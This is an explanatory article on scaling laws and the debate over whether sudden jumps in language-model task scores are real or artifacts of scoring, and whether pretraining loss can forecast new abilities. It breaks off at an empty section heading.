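# Smooth pretraining loss and abrupt task performance as an AI warning signal

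## What are pretraining loss and task performance, and why compare them?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Developers build them in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into a product through finetuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is the base model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Task performance is a score on something people want done, such as adding two numbers or writing a program that runs.

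As models grow, pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve that developers can project before training the next model. But some task scores stay near zero while computing power increases by several orders of magnitude, then rise steeply. A steep rise could bring a dangerous ability as easily as a useful one, so researchers have asked whether loss and task scores together could give warning of dangerous abilities. Others argue that the steep rise results from how the tasks are scored.

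### Loss, perplexity and tokenizers

The pieces of text are called tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into them. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that really came next. For a text of *N* tokens the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

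where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token after seeing all the tokens before it. A token predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss. A token that the model thought nearly impossible adds a great deal.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four tokens of a text. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.15. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 3.2, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the last token 0.4 and the others the same probabilities as before, the loss drops to 0.80 and the perplexity to 2.2. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* uses that name for the company's own measurements.

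Developers measure loss on held-out data, which is text they keep out of training, because a model could otherwise do well by reciting memorised passages. The choice of text also matters. For example, OpenAI reports loss on its internal codebase but acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those older models were trained on.

Per-token losses are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. Suppose one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. Both models assign the word the same probability, but the second model's loss per token is 0.69, half as much. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a remedy from Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, which is to report bits per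 byte. This is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the raw text, a count that is the same for every tokenizer.

### The curve that loss follows

With text and tokenizer fixed, loss falls with scale in a regular way. A common form of the scaling law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{a}}$$

*C* is the training compute, usually measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. *A* sets the size of the avoidable part of the error, and the exponent *a* sets how fast extra compute reduces it. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. For example, after "the winner of the raffle was", even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over many names.

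Suppose, with invented numbers, that *E* = 1.5, *a* = 0.1 and the starting loss is 2.50, so the avoidable part is 1.00. Ten times the compute multiplies that part by 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 0.79, and the loss falls to 2.29. Another tenfold increase brings it to 2.13, and another to 2.00. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less, but it removes the same proportion of the avoidable part. Plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic, the avoidable part is therefore a straight line.

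*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that real models follow such lines closely, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. This holds only when model size, data and compute grow together, because a shortage of any one of them limits the gain. The paper also identifies the floor of the curve as the entropy of the data and warns that it is hard to estimate beforehand. In 2026, OpenAI still does not know the value of this floor, *E*, for its own test set. It expects small reductions in loss near the floor to accompany larger leaps in ability, but has not measured this.

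### How testers score tasks

Testers score models in several ways. Under exact match, an answer earns a point only if it is identical to the reference answer. Multiple-choice tests measure the share of questions on which the model prefers the right option. For programming, testers often have the model write many programs and report the percentage that solve the problem, called the pass rate.

All of these scores range from what guessing would earn to 100%. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test and practically zero when the answer must exactly match a long number. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that Srivastava and colleagues assembled in 2022, uses a formula to put its tasks on one scale. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives the formula as (raw − low)/(high − low). If "low" is the guessing rate and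 "high" is 100%, a raw 40% on a four-option test becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%.

When models score at or near zero on a task, the score gives almost no information about progress. Suppose two models are asked for 417 + 385, and the smaller one assigns "802" a probability of 0.1% while the larger one assigns it 5%. If both answer with a wrong number that they assign a higher probability, both score zero under exact match, even though the loss on the right answer is 6.9 for the smaller model and 3.0 for the larger. Similarly, two models that answer everything correctly get the same score, even if one assigns the right answers a higher probability.

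This loss covers only the answers to one task, while pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text. Sums like this one make up a tiny share of that text.

### How the puzzle arose

The contrast between smooth loss and abrupt scores became a research topic in 2022, with models that are now several generations old. Ganguli and colleagues described a paradox in which developers can predict a model's general loss before training it, but not which specific tasks it will be able to do. Their clearest case was three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion model scored 60%. The pass rate of Google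 models that write programs rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after changing very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

One proposed explanation is statistical. Any single task is a small part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes slowly, much as tomorrow's weather is harder to predict than the seasonal average. The practical worry is that predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models by making the investment less risky, while tests on smaller models may give no warning of harmful abilities in the larger ones.

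Four months later, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large models have. Most later work uses this definition. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays near the guessing rate up to some threshold and then rises well above it. They added that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the curve from the smaller models.

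A flat performance curve can mislead, as results on the Word in Context benchmark show. The benchmark tests whether a model understands how a word's meaning depends on its sentence. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that redesign, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, though its 62-billion-parameter version did not.

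The plots deserve some caution because they have few points. According to Wei and colleagues, the second-largest Gopher model in their MMLU comparison had 7 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as the largest, so the plot can't show whether scores rose steadily or jumped between those two sizes. The scale at which an ability appears also isn't fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

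Wei and colleagues also checked whether the models were improving before their scores rose, by comparing LaMDA's scores on six BIG-bench tasks with its cross-entropy loss on the correct answers. Up to 27 billion parameters, the scores stayed close to chance while the loss fell. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on wrong answers fell too, and accuracy rose only at the model size where the losses on right and wrong answers diverged. So the smaller models were learning something that did not show in their scores. However, Wei and colleagues could not use this to predict the size at which scores would jump.

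### Breakthroughness

BIG-bench supplied a number for what others had judged by eye. The project had 450 authors at 132 institutions and comprised 204 tasks. One of its measures, breakthroughness, compares the total gain in score across a series of models with the typical gain from one model to the next. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formula, for scores *y<sub>i</sub>* in order of model size, as

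$$B = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

where *I(y)* is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest came from a smaller model than the lowest. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, work through four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points, the steps are 5, 10 and 70, the median step is 10, and *B* is 8.5. Had the scores risen by equal steps from 5% to 90%, *B* would have been 3. A companion measure, linearity, puts the mean in place of the median, so that one big step enlarges the denominator and lowers the result: 2.1 for the uneven series, 3 for the even one.

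Breakthroughness is sensitive to small differences between scores near zero. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 80 give a value of 80, while scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 80 give 800, though the two plots would look alike. The formula also uses the scores without adjustment, so any peculiarity of the scoring rule can carry over into the result.

The results already suggested that rule might explain the abrupt leaps. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to BIG-bench, performance improved gradually on tasks that required knowledge or memorisation, whereas breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or brittle metrics. Berti and colleagues report that some of the leaps, on tasks such as identifying chemical elements, disappeared when the BIG-bench team gave partial credit.

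### An alarm, a forecast, or an artifact

People often conflate two ways of using pretraining loss and task performance as a warning signal. The first treats an unexpected task score as an alarm. An evaluator uses earlier models to estimate the task score expected at a given loss, tests the new model, and investigates if its score is far from the estimate. The second treats loss as a leading indicator. When loss nears a value at which some ability is known to appear, the evaluator predicts the jump in task performance before anyone has observed it.

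In a hypothetical family of models, losses of 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1 went with scores of 26%, 27% and 28% on a four-option test. The next model has a loss of 2.0 and scores 55%. The trend implied 29%, so an alarm that detects gaps between actual and expected scores goes off. By then the model already has the ability, so the alarm is useful mainly if a surprise on this test makes surprises elsewhere more likely. Someone using loss as a leading indicator could have given warning while the new model was still training, but only if they knew, perhaps from another family of models, that scores on this test rise sharply at a loss of around 2.05. They would count a gap of 26 points as a failed forecast.

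The forecasting and alarm proposals therefore need different evidence. If forecasting succeeds, the alarm has fewer jumps to detect, because a jump predicted from the loss is not unexpected. The case for forecasting rests on studies such as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which relates abilities to pretraining loss instead of model size. Wei and colleagues had earlier plotted MMLU scores against perplexity, but perplexity and compute were so closely correlated in their models that the plots could not show which better predicted the scores.

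OpenAI holds a weaker version of the forecasting view. It expects "further transformative capabilities" once its log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but it doesn't know which ones, and it admits that it wasn't clear beforehand at what loss values earlier abilities would appear. The forecast is vague, but it has some urgency if OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before, as *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports.

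Both proposals conflict with the view of Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that the gap is a metric artifact. They argued that models improve steadily and all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look sudden. Wei and colleagues had already considered this possibility and judged it at best a partial explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which have no partly correct answers for the scoring to miss.

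If the artifact view is correct, it is a bigger problem for the alarm than for forecasting. Whether an alarm based on the gap went off for a given model would depend on how the testers chose to score its answers. A forecaster could switch to a score that gives partial credit and extend a smooth curve, but would still have to convert partial credit into complete success. For some of the abilities that worry safety researchers, only complete success matters. For example, a program for breaking into a computer system has to work from beginning to end.

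## How can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

A task score can jump while a model improves steadily if the score counts only complete successes. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) models this effect mathematically and tests the explanation on published cases of emergence.

### From loss to exact match

The derivation begins with a smooth loss curve. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters has a loss per token of *ℓ(N)* on the correct answers to some task, and that this loss falls as a power law:

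$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

Here *c* and *a* are positive constants. The power law is only an example, and any smooth decline would work. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the right token, then *p* = e<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>. As the loss falls smoothly towards zero, *p* rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose the answer is *L* tokens long and the tester scores it by exact match. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

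$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

A tester who counts wrong tokens instead will find about *L*(1 − *p*) per answer, a number that falls linearly as *p* rises. The table compares the two scores for ten-token answers. Loss is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and the last column shows the range that would contain about 95% of results on a 100-question test.

| Chance that a token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right | Number right out of 100 |
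|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% | 0 or 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% | 0 to 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% | 25 to 44 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% | 50 to 70 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% | 85 to 96 |

The first two improvements in the table each remove two token errors per answer, but the first raises the exact-match score by 3 points and the second by 32.

Longer answers shift the rise towards larger models. They do not make it steeper on a plot with a logarithmic scale for model size, because multiplying *L* by ten has the same effect on the formula as multiplying the loss by ten. The curve for one-token answers has the same shape, but its flat part covers models so small that testers rarely include them.

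### What a short test fails to register

The smallest score above zero on a 100-question test is 1%. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in 1,024 attempts, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on that test. A much weaker model that gets each token right 30% of the time will almost certainly score zero too. The tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing the better model succeed at least once.

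Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test and set it at one divided by the number of questions. They say apparent jumps can also result from having too few large models to test. If a tester had only the models with *p* = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, the scores would be roughly 0%, 3% and 60%, and the tester would miss the steady climb between the last two.

### If errors are not independent

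A language model's probability for a whole answer is exactly the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Using one average value of *p* for every token of every question is an approximation. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

Suppose a model gets every token right in nine sums out of ten and every token wrong in the tenth. Its token accuracy and exact-match score are both 90%, whereas the formula gives an exact-match score of 35%. When mistakes bunch together like this, exact match rises in step with token accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot turn steady progress into a jump. The artifact explanation is therefore weaker when mistakes are concentrated in a few hard questions than when they are spread thinly across all of them.

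*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) found that the simple formula, which multiplies a constant chance of success per token, fits more recent models poorly. The study gave about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, covering eight repetitive tasks such as adding numbers or reversing a list. Its analysis suggests that errors on different tokens are correlated. In its alternative explanation, small errors accumulate in the attention mechanism, which selects the earlier tokens to use, and the model fails when the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then stays near 100% for short tasks and declines as a power of length for long ones, more slowly than the geometric decline of *p<sup>L</sup>*.

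*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises the related objection that taking the most common of several answers from a model improves accuracy more than uniform, independent errors would allow. The paper keeps the multiplication but groups tokens by how much they depend on distant parts of the text.

These results limit where the formula applies, but they do not show that it fails for the older models in the dispute. The 2026 experiments used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Schaeffer and colleagues directly checked the relation between accuracy and length for GPT-3's arithmetic.

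### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored twice

Schaeffer and colleagues used four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. With two worked examples in the prompt, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. The team scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

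Scores on answers of four or five digits rose sharply under exact match but improved gradually from each model to the next under token edit distance. The team also generated more test questions, which allowed finer measurement of accuracy and showed that even the smallest model scored above chance. As the answers grew longer, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as *p<sup>L</sup>* implies, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

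This is good evidence that the small models had some ability to do the sums and that the original test missed it. The evidence for a smooth curve is weaker. There were only four model sizes, and the largest was 26 times as big as the next, so the data cannot show what happens between those two.

Jason Wei, first author of the paper that defined emergent abilities, accepted that some jumps disappear under softer metrics but denied that this made them unimportant. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37, and adds that any rule for giving partial credit would be arbitrary. For example, if each digit is a token, token edit distance gives 37 and 98 the same credit because each has one wrong digit, though 37 is off by 1 and 98 is off by 60.

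Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this reply by acknowledging that the best metric may depend on what people prefer. They say they know of no study of whether human judgement itself has a threshold.

### Chains of steps

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar reply, using the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, he accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under another metric, but denies that all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a series of successful steps, and one mistake can spoil all the later ones. In that case the product *p<sup>L</sup>* describes the task itself, not only the scoring rule, and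 the value to the user jumps from nothing to a great deal once nearly all the steps work.

The same arithmetic shows how quickly the length of a feasible task can grow. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve *p<sup>H</sup>* = *s* for the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with success rate *s*:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps without a mistake. If its accuracy rises to 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

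In practice, accuracy per step does not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the experimenters supplied an error-free history, and it fell further when they inserted mistakes into that history. Earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models. For the other models, estimating *p* from the first step would greatly overestimate success on long tasks.

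### The BIG-bench survey

Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore GPT-3's answers because they had access to the model, but they could not query most of the other models with reported jumps. They therefore checked which metrics the jumps appeared under in the published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if an emergent ability is a property of a model and a task, it should appear under every reasonable metric.

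Schaeffer and colleagues first applied the BIG-bench team's "breakthroughness" formula, which scores how suddenly performance improves with scale. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a second analysis, they used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand and found jumps under only 4 of the 39 metrics. Two of those, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

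That percentage partly depends on how many tasks use each metric, since a metric used on more tasks has more chances to produce a jump. But BIG-bench often scores a task with several metrics, and Schaeffer and colleagues take the absence of jumps under the other metrics as evidence for their view. They also warn that some jumps may be due to chance, because BIG-bench yields so many curves. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues wrongly put the total at around a million).

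The prominence of multiple-choice grade matters because Wei and colleagues had cited multiple-choice tasks as evidence against the artifact explanation. But these tasks are also scored with a threshold. Suppose a question has two options, and successive models give the right one probabilities of 0.30, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. The grades for that question are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which with two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls steadily from 0.49 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24.

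Schaeffer and colleagues tried this substitution on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-bench had made available. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

A threshold on each question does not fully explain a jump in a benchmark's average score. If the model crosses the threshold on different questions at different sizes, the average will rise gradually. It rises steeply only if the model crosses the threshold on many questions at about the same size, and the metric alone does not explain why that would happen.

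Wei and colleagues had also tried metrics that give partial credit on three tasks in which the model writes its own answer, and the jumps remained. These metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these metrics can also change abruptly. BLEU, for example, multiplies the match scores for sequences of one, two, three and four words. A three-word answer identical to the reference can therefore score zero, because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, both metrics fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

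### Jumps made to order

In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues reversed the procedure by choosing metrics that would make the abilities of image-processing networks seem to appear abruptly. They knew of no reports of abrupt abilities in such networks.

They first trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on the small photographs of the CIFAR100 collection. As the networks grew, the average reconstruction error declined smoothly. The team then scored each network by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs this score stayed low and then rose sharply. When they gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly, they obtained similar curves from transformers that classified handwritten characters and from convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits.

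These experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump. They cannot show that a metric caused any particular jump in a language model, so the argument relies more on the rescoring of GPT-3 and LaMDA. The paper says that nothing in it rules out genuine emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that there was no evidence of larger models being more than the sum of their parts. Later papers, including *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, have reported jumps under continuous metrics.

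### From measurement to forecasting

The argument gives good reason not to treat a steep rise in a score, by itself, as evidence that anything changed abruptly inside the model. Showing that such rises can be forecast requires more evidence. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine, in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". But his team's tests compared the shapes of curves for existing models, and none used small models to forecast the score of a larger one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in the same article that the paper does not explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

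Wei said a forecaster could settle the matter by measuring both the loss on correct answers and the exact-match score of several small models, projecting the loss to a larger model, and converting the projected loss into an exact-match score. He agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it made such a forecast possible, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

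A small error in predicting per-token accuracy becomes a large error in predicting whole-answer accuracy. If a forecaster expects each token of a ten-token answer to be right 90% of the time and the true figure is 95%, the predicted score is 35% and the actual score is 60%, even though the forecaster misjudged the loss by only 0.05 nats per token.

The projection is difficult too, because the loss on a particular task need not follow the curve for text in general. For example, GPT-3's score on three-digit addition jumped from 8% to 80% with a thirteenfold increase in size. If the formula holds, the loss on a whole answer is the negative logarithm of the score, so it fell from 2.5 to 0.22 nats, an elevenfold drop. A smooth power law could produce that drop, but it would have to be far steeper than the curve for general pretraining loss, and nobody could have worked out the steeper curve from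 the pretraining curve alone.

Measuring the loss on the task itself might not have been enough either. For the three LaMDA tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on correct answers bent downwards at about the model size where scores began to rise sharply. In a later post, Wei wrote that the bend for one of these tasks, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, was too large to predict from the earlier trend.

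Schaeffer and colleagues advise forecasters to prefer continuous metrics or to collect enough test data to measure very low scores accurately. PassUntil, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes as having practically unlimited resolution, takes the second approach. Both approaches require the forecaster to have chosen a task and to know what a correct answer looks like. Barak doubts this is always possible, because people often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before someone has solved it. A developer might therefore predict the next model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

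## Which jumps remain when the metric is changed?

Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps in GPT-3's and LaMDA's performance disappeared when they gave partial credit for answers. Researchers who applied continuous metrics to other models found that some jumps remained, though they disagree about the cause.

### A bend at a loss of 2.2

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, of Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, argue that pretraining loss is a better measure of how much a model has learned than its size. A small model trained on a lot of text can end with a lower loss than a large model trained on little. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on one mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. The two smaller models saw 3 trillion tokens and the largest saw 2.5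 trillion. The team saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested these copies on twelve tasks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. This gave them dozens of points per model, whereas the GPT-3 comparison had only four models in all.

On eight tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school maths problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The threshold was about the same for all four tasks and all three models.

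Berti and colleagues describe the improvement below the loss threshold of 2.2 as abrupt, but Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs". The curve bends at the threshold but does not jump. The bend still makes forecasting hard, because a forecaster who extrapolated from the flat part of the curve would predict chance-level performance at every lower loss.

Du and colleagues use the result to redefine emergence: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They then work out what a loss threshold implies for model size. If several models train on the same number of tokens, their loss follows the usual scaling law, with the number of parameters *N* in place of compute:

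$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *L<sub>∞</sub>* is the irreducible loss, and *N<sub>0</sub>* and *α* are constants. Setting the loss equal to the threshold *η* and solving for *N* gives the size at which scores leave the guessing level:

$$N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *N<sub>0</sub>* is 1 million, *L<sub>∞</sub>* is 1.7 and *α* is 0.1. A threshold of 2.2 corresponds to about 1 billion parameters, and a threshold of 2.1 to about 9.5 billion. A forecaster who misjudges the threshold by 0.1 would misjudge the size of the first capable model by a factor of nine.

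The definition is broad enough that it may also cover the eight tasks that improved smoothly. An untrained model can do none of the twelve tasks, so those eight may have thresholds at losses higher than the plots cover. Du and colleagues think the two groups differ in difficulty. RACE, a reading test, uses a prompt format similar to MMLU's, but its scores rose from the start. RACE asks about a passage included in the prompt, while MMLU requires outside knowledge.

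The team also trained 28 smaller models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their scores mostly fell on the same curves as those of the larger models, but all 28 scored close to chance on the four threshold tasks. A check on Meta's open LLaMA models covered only question answering and commonsense reasoning, so it did not test the threshold. The evidence for the bend therefore comes from three training runs. The threshold loss of 2.2 is also specific to one corpus and one tokenizer, so it is not directly comparable with the loss levels that OpenAI associates with new abilities.

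### Correct-choice probability and the Brier score

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is either 0 or 1, so the bend could have come from the scoring rule. Du and colleagues rescored the saved models on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which over *Q* questions with *C* options each is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2$$

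where *ŷ<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability the model gives to option *j* of question *i*, and *y<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. This version adds the errors on every option, so on a two-option question it comes to twice the squared error on the right option alone.

The bend appeared under both metrics. The Brier score (lower is better) also fell before the loss reached the threshold, but Du and colleagues warn against reading this as the steady progress that Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Until the loss reached the threshold, the models' scores were no better than 0.75, which is what a model that knows nothing would get by giving each of four options 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²).

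A model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. Suppose that on a four-option question it gives 70% to an option picked at random and 10% to each of the others. Its score is 0.12 when the pick is right, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1.32 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.02. If the model then learns to spread its probability evenly, its score improves from 1.02 to 0.75, though its average probability on the right option is still 25%. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA under the Brier score could have come from the model becoming less overconfident in this way.

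A model can also clearly beat guessing and still have a Brier score worse than 0.75. If it gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others, and is right 40% of the time, its score is about 1.15. The probability on the right option is therefore better evidence than the Brier score, and it also began to rise only below the threshold.

Du and colleagues did not rescore the maths problems, which are graded by exact match, so small errors multiplying together could still explain the bend in those scores.

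### Runs that differ only in their seed

A training run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, including the model's starting parameter values and the order of its training examples. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so their plots cannot show how much of a jump is due to chance. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues measured this for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using transformers small enough to train in a few hours. At each size they trained 250 models to count and 200 to add, changing only the seed. They then tested counting at length 60, after training on lengths up to 30, and addition at length 40, after training on lengths up to 35.

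At many model sizes, the scores split into a low cluster and a high cluster, with few runs in between. The same counting task could look either emergent or smooth depending on the seed. Seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve across sizes, and seed 205 gave the one closest to linear.

The average score can rise smoothly while individual runs jump. In a hypothetical example with ten runs at each of four sizes, a run scores 5% if it fails to learn the task and 90% if it succeeds.

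| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 of 10 | 13.5% | 5% |
| Second | 3 of 10 | 30.5% | 5% |
| Third | 6 of 10 | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 9 of 10 | 81.5% | 90% |

The average score climbs by 17 to 26 points at each step, but a developer who trains one model per size won't see that gradual climb. They will probably see 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and report a jump at the third size. With other seeds, the jump could come one size earlier, or the score could rise, fall back and rise again. The averages of 30% and 56% reflect the changing odds of success, and no single run scores either.

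In the addition experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually. The one exception was between two and three layers, where successful runs appeared suddenly. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for learning the task. Most runs still failed at that size, and only larger models usually succeeded. Someone with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

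Exact match could have produced the clusters by itself, so the team also used a continuous metric, the loss on each answer's worst token, averaged over all answers. The runs still formed clusters under this metric.

Zhao and colleagues also tested real language models, though they lacked the resources to pretrain many from scratch. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions, with 80 runs per mixture. When practice questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above. All runs of the larger model scored around or above 25%. The smaller model's MMLU losses also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution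 (*p* < 0.001).

This experiment is weaker evidence about what the models know than about whether they can follow the answer format. The runs that scored near 0%, far below the guessing rate, failed because they did not produce a valid multiple-choice answer. All 80 runs also began with most of a pretrained model intact, so they differed less than 80 independent pretraining runs would.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. The correct rule of English depends on sentence structure, and the other depends only on word order. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. Models with three layers scored around 70%, without a clear split between runs. With six layers, most of the 80 runs followed the correct rule and scored 100%, while some followed the other rule and scored 0%. Even averaging over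 seeds did not always produce a smooth curve. When the team varied the training data instead of the model size, the average jumped from near 0% to 80% once a tenth of the sentences favoured the correct rule.

Across 80 seeds, the training losses formed a single smooth peak, while the losses on MMLU were irregularly clustered. A developer could not have told from training loss alone which runs had learned to answer MMLU questions. This is the most awkward result for anyone who hopes to use loss as a warning.

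### When easy and hard questions cancel out

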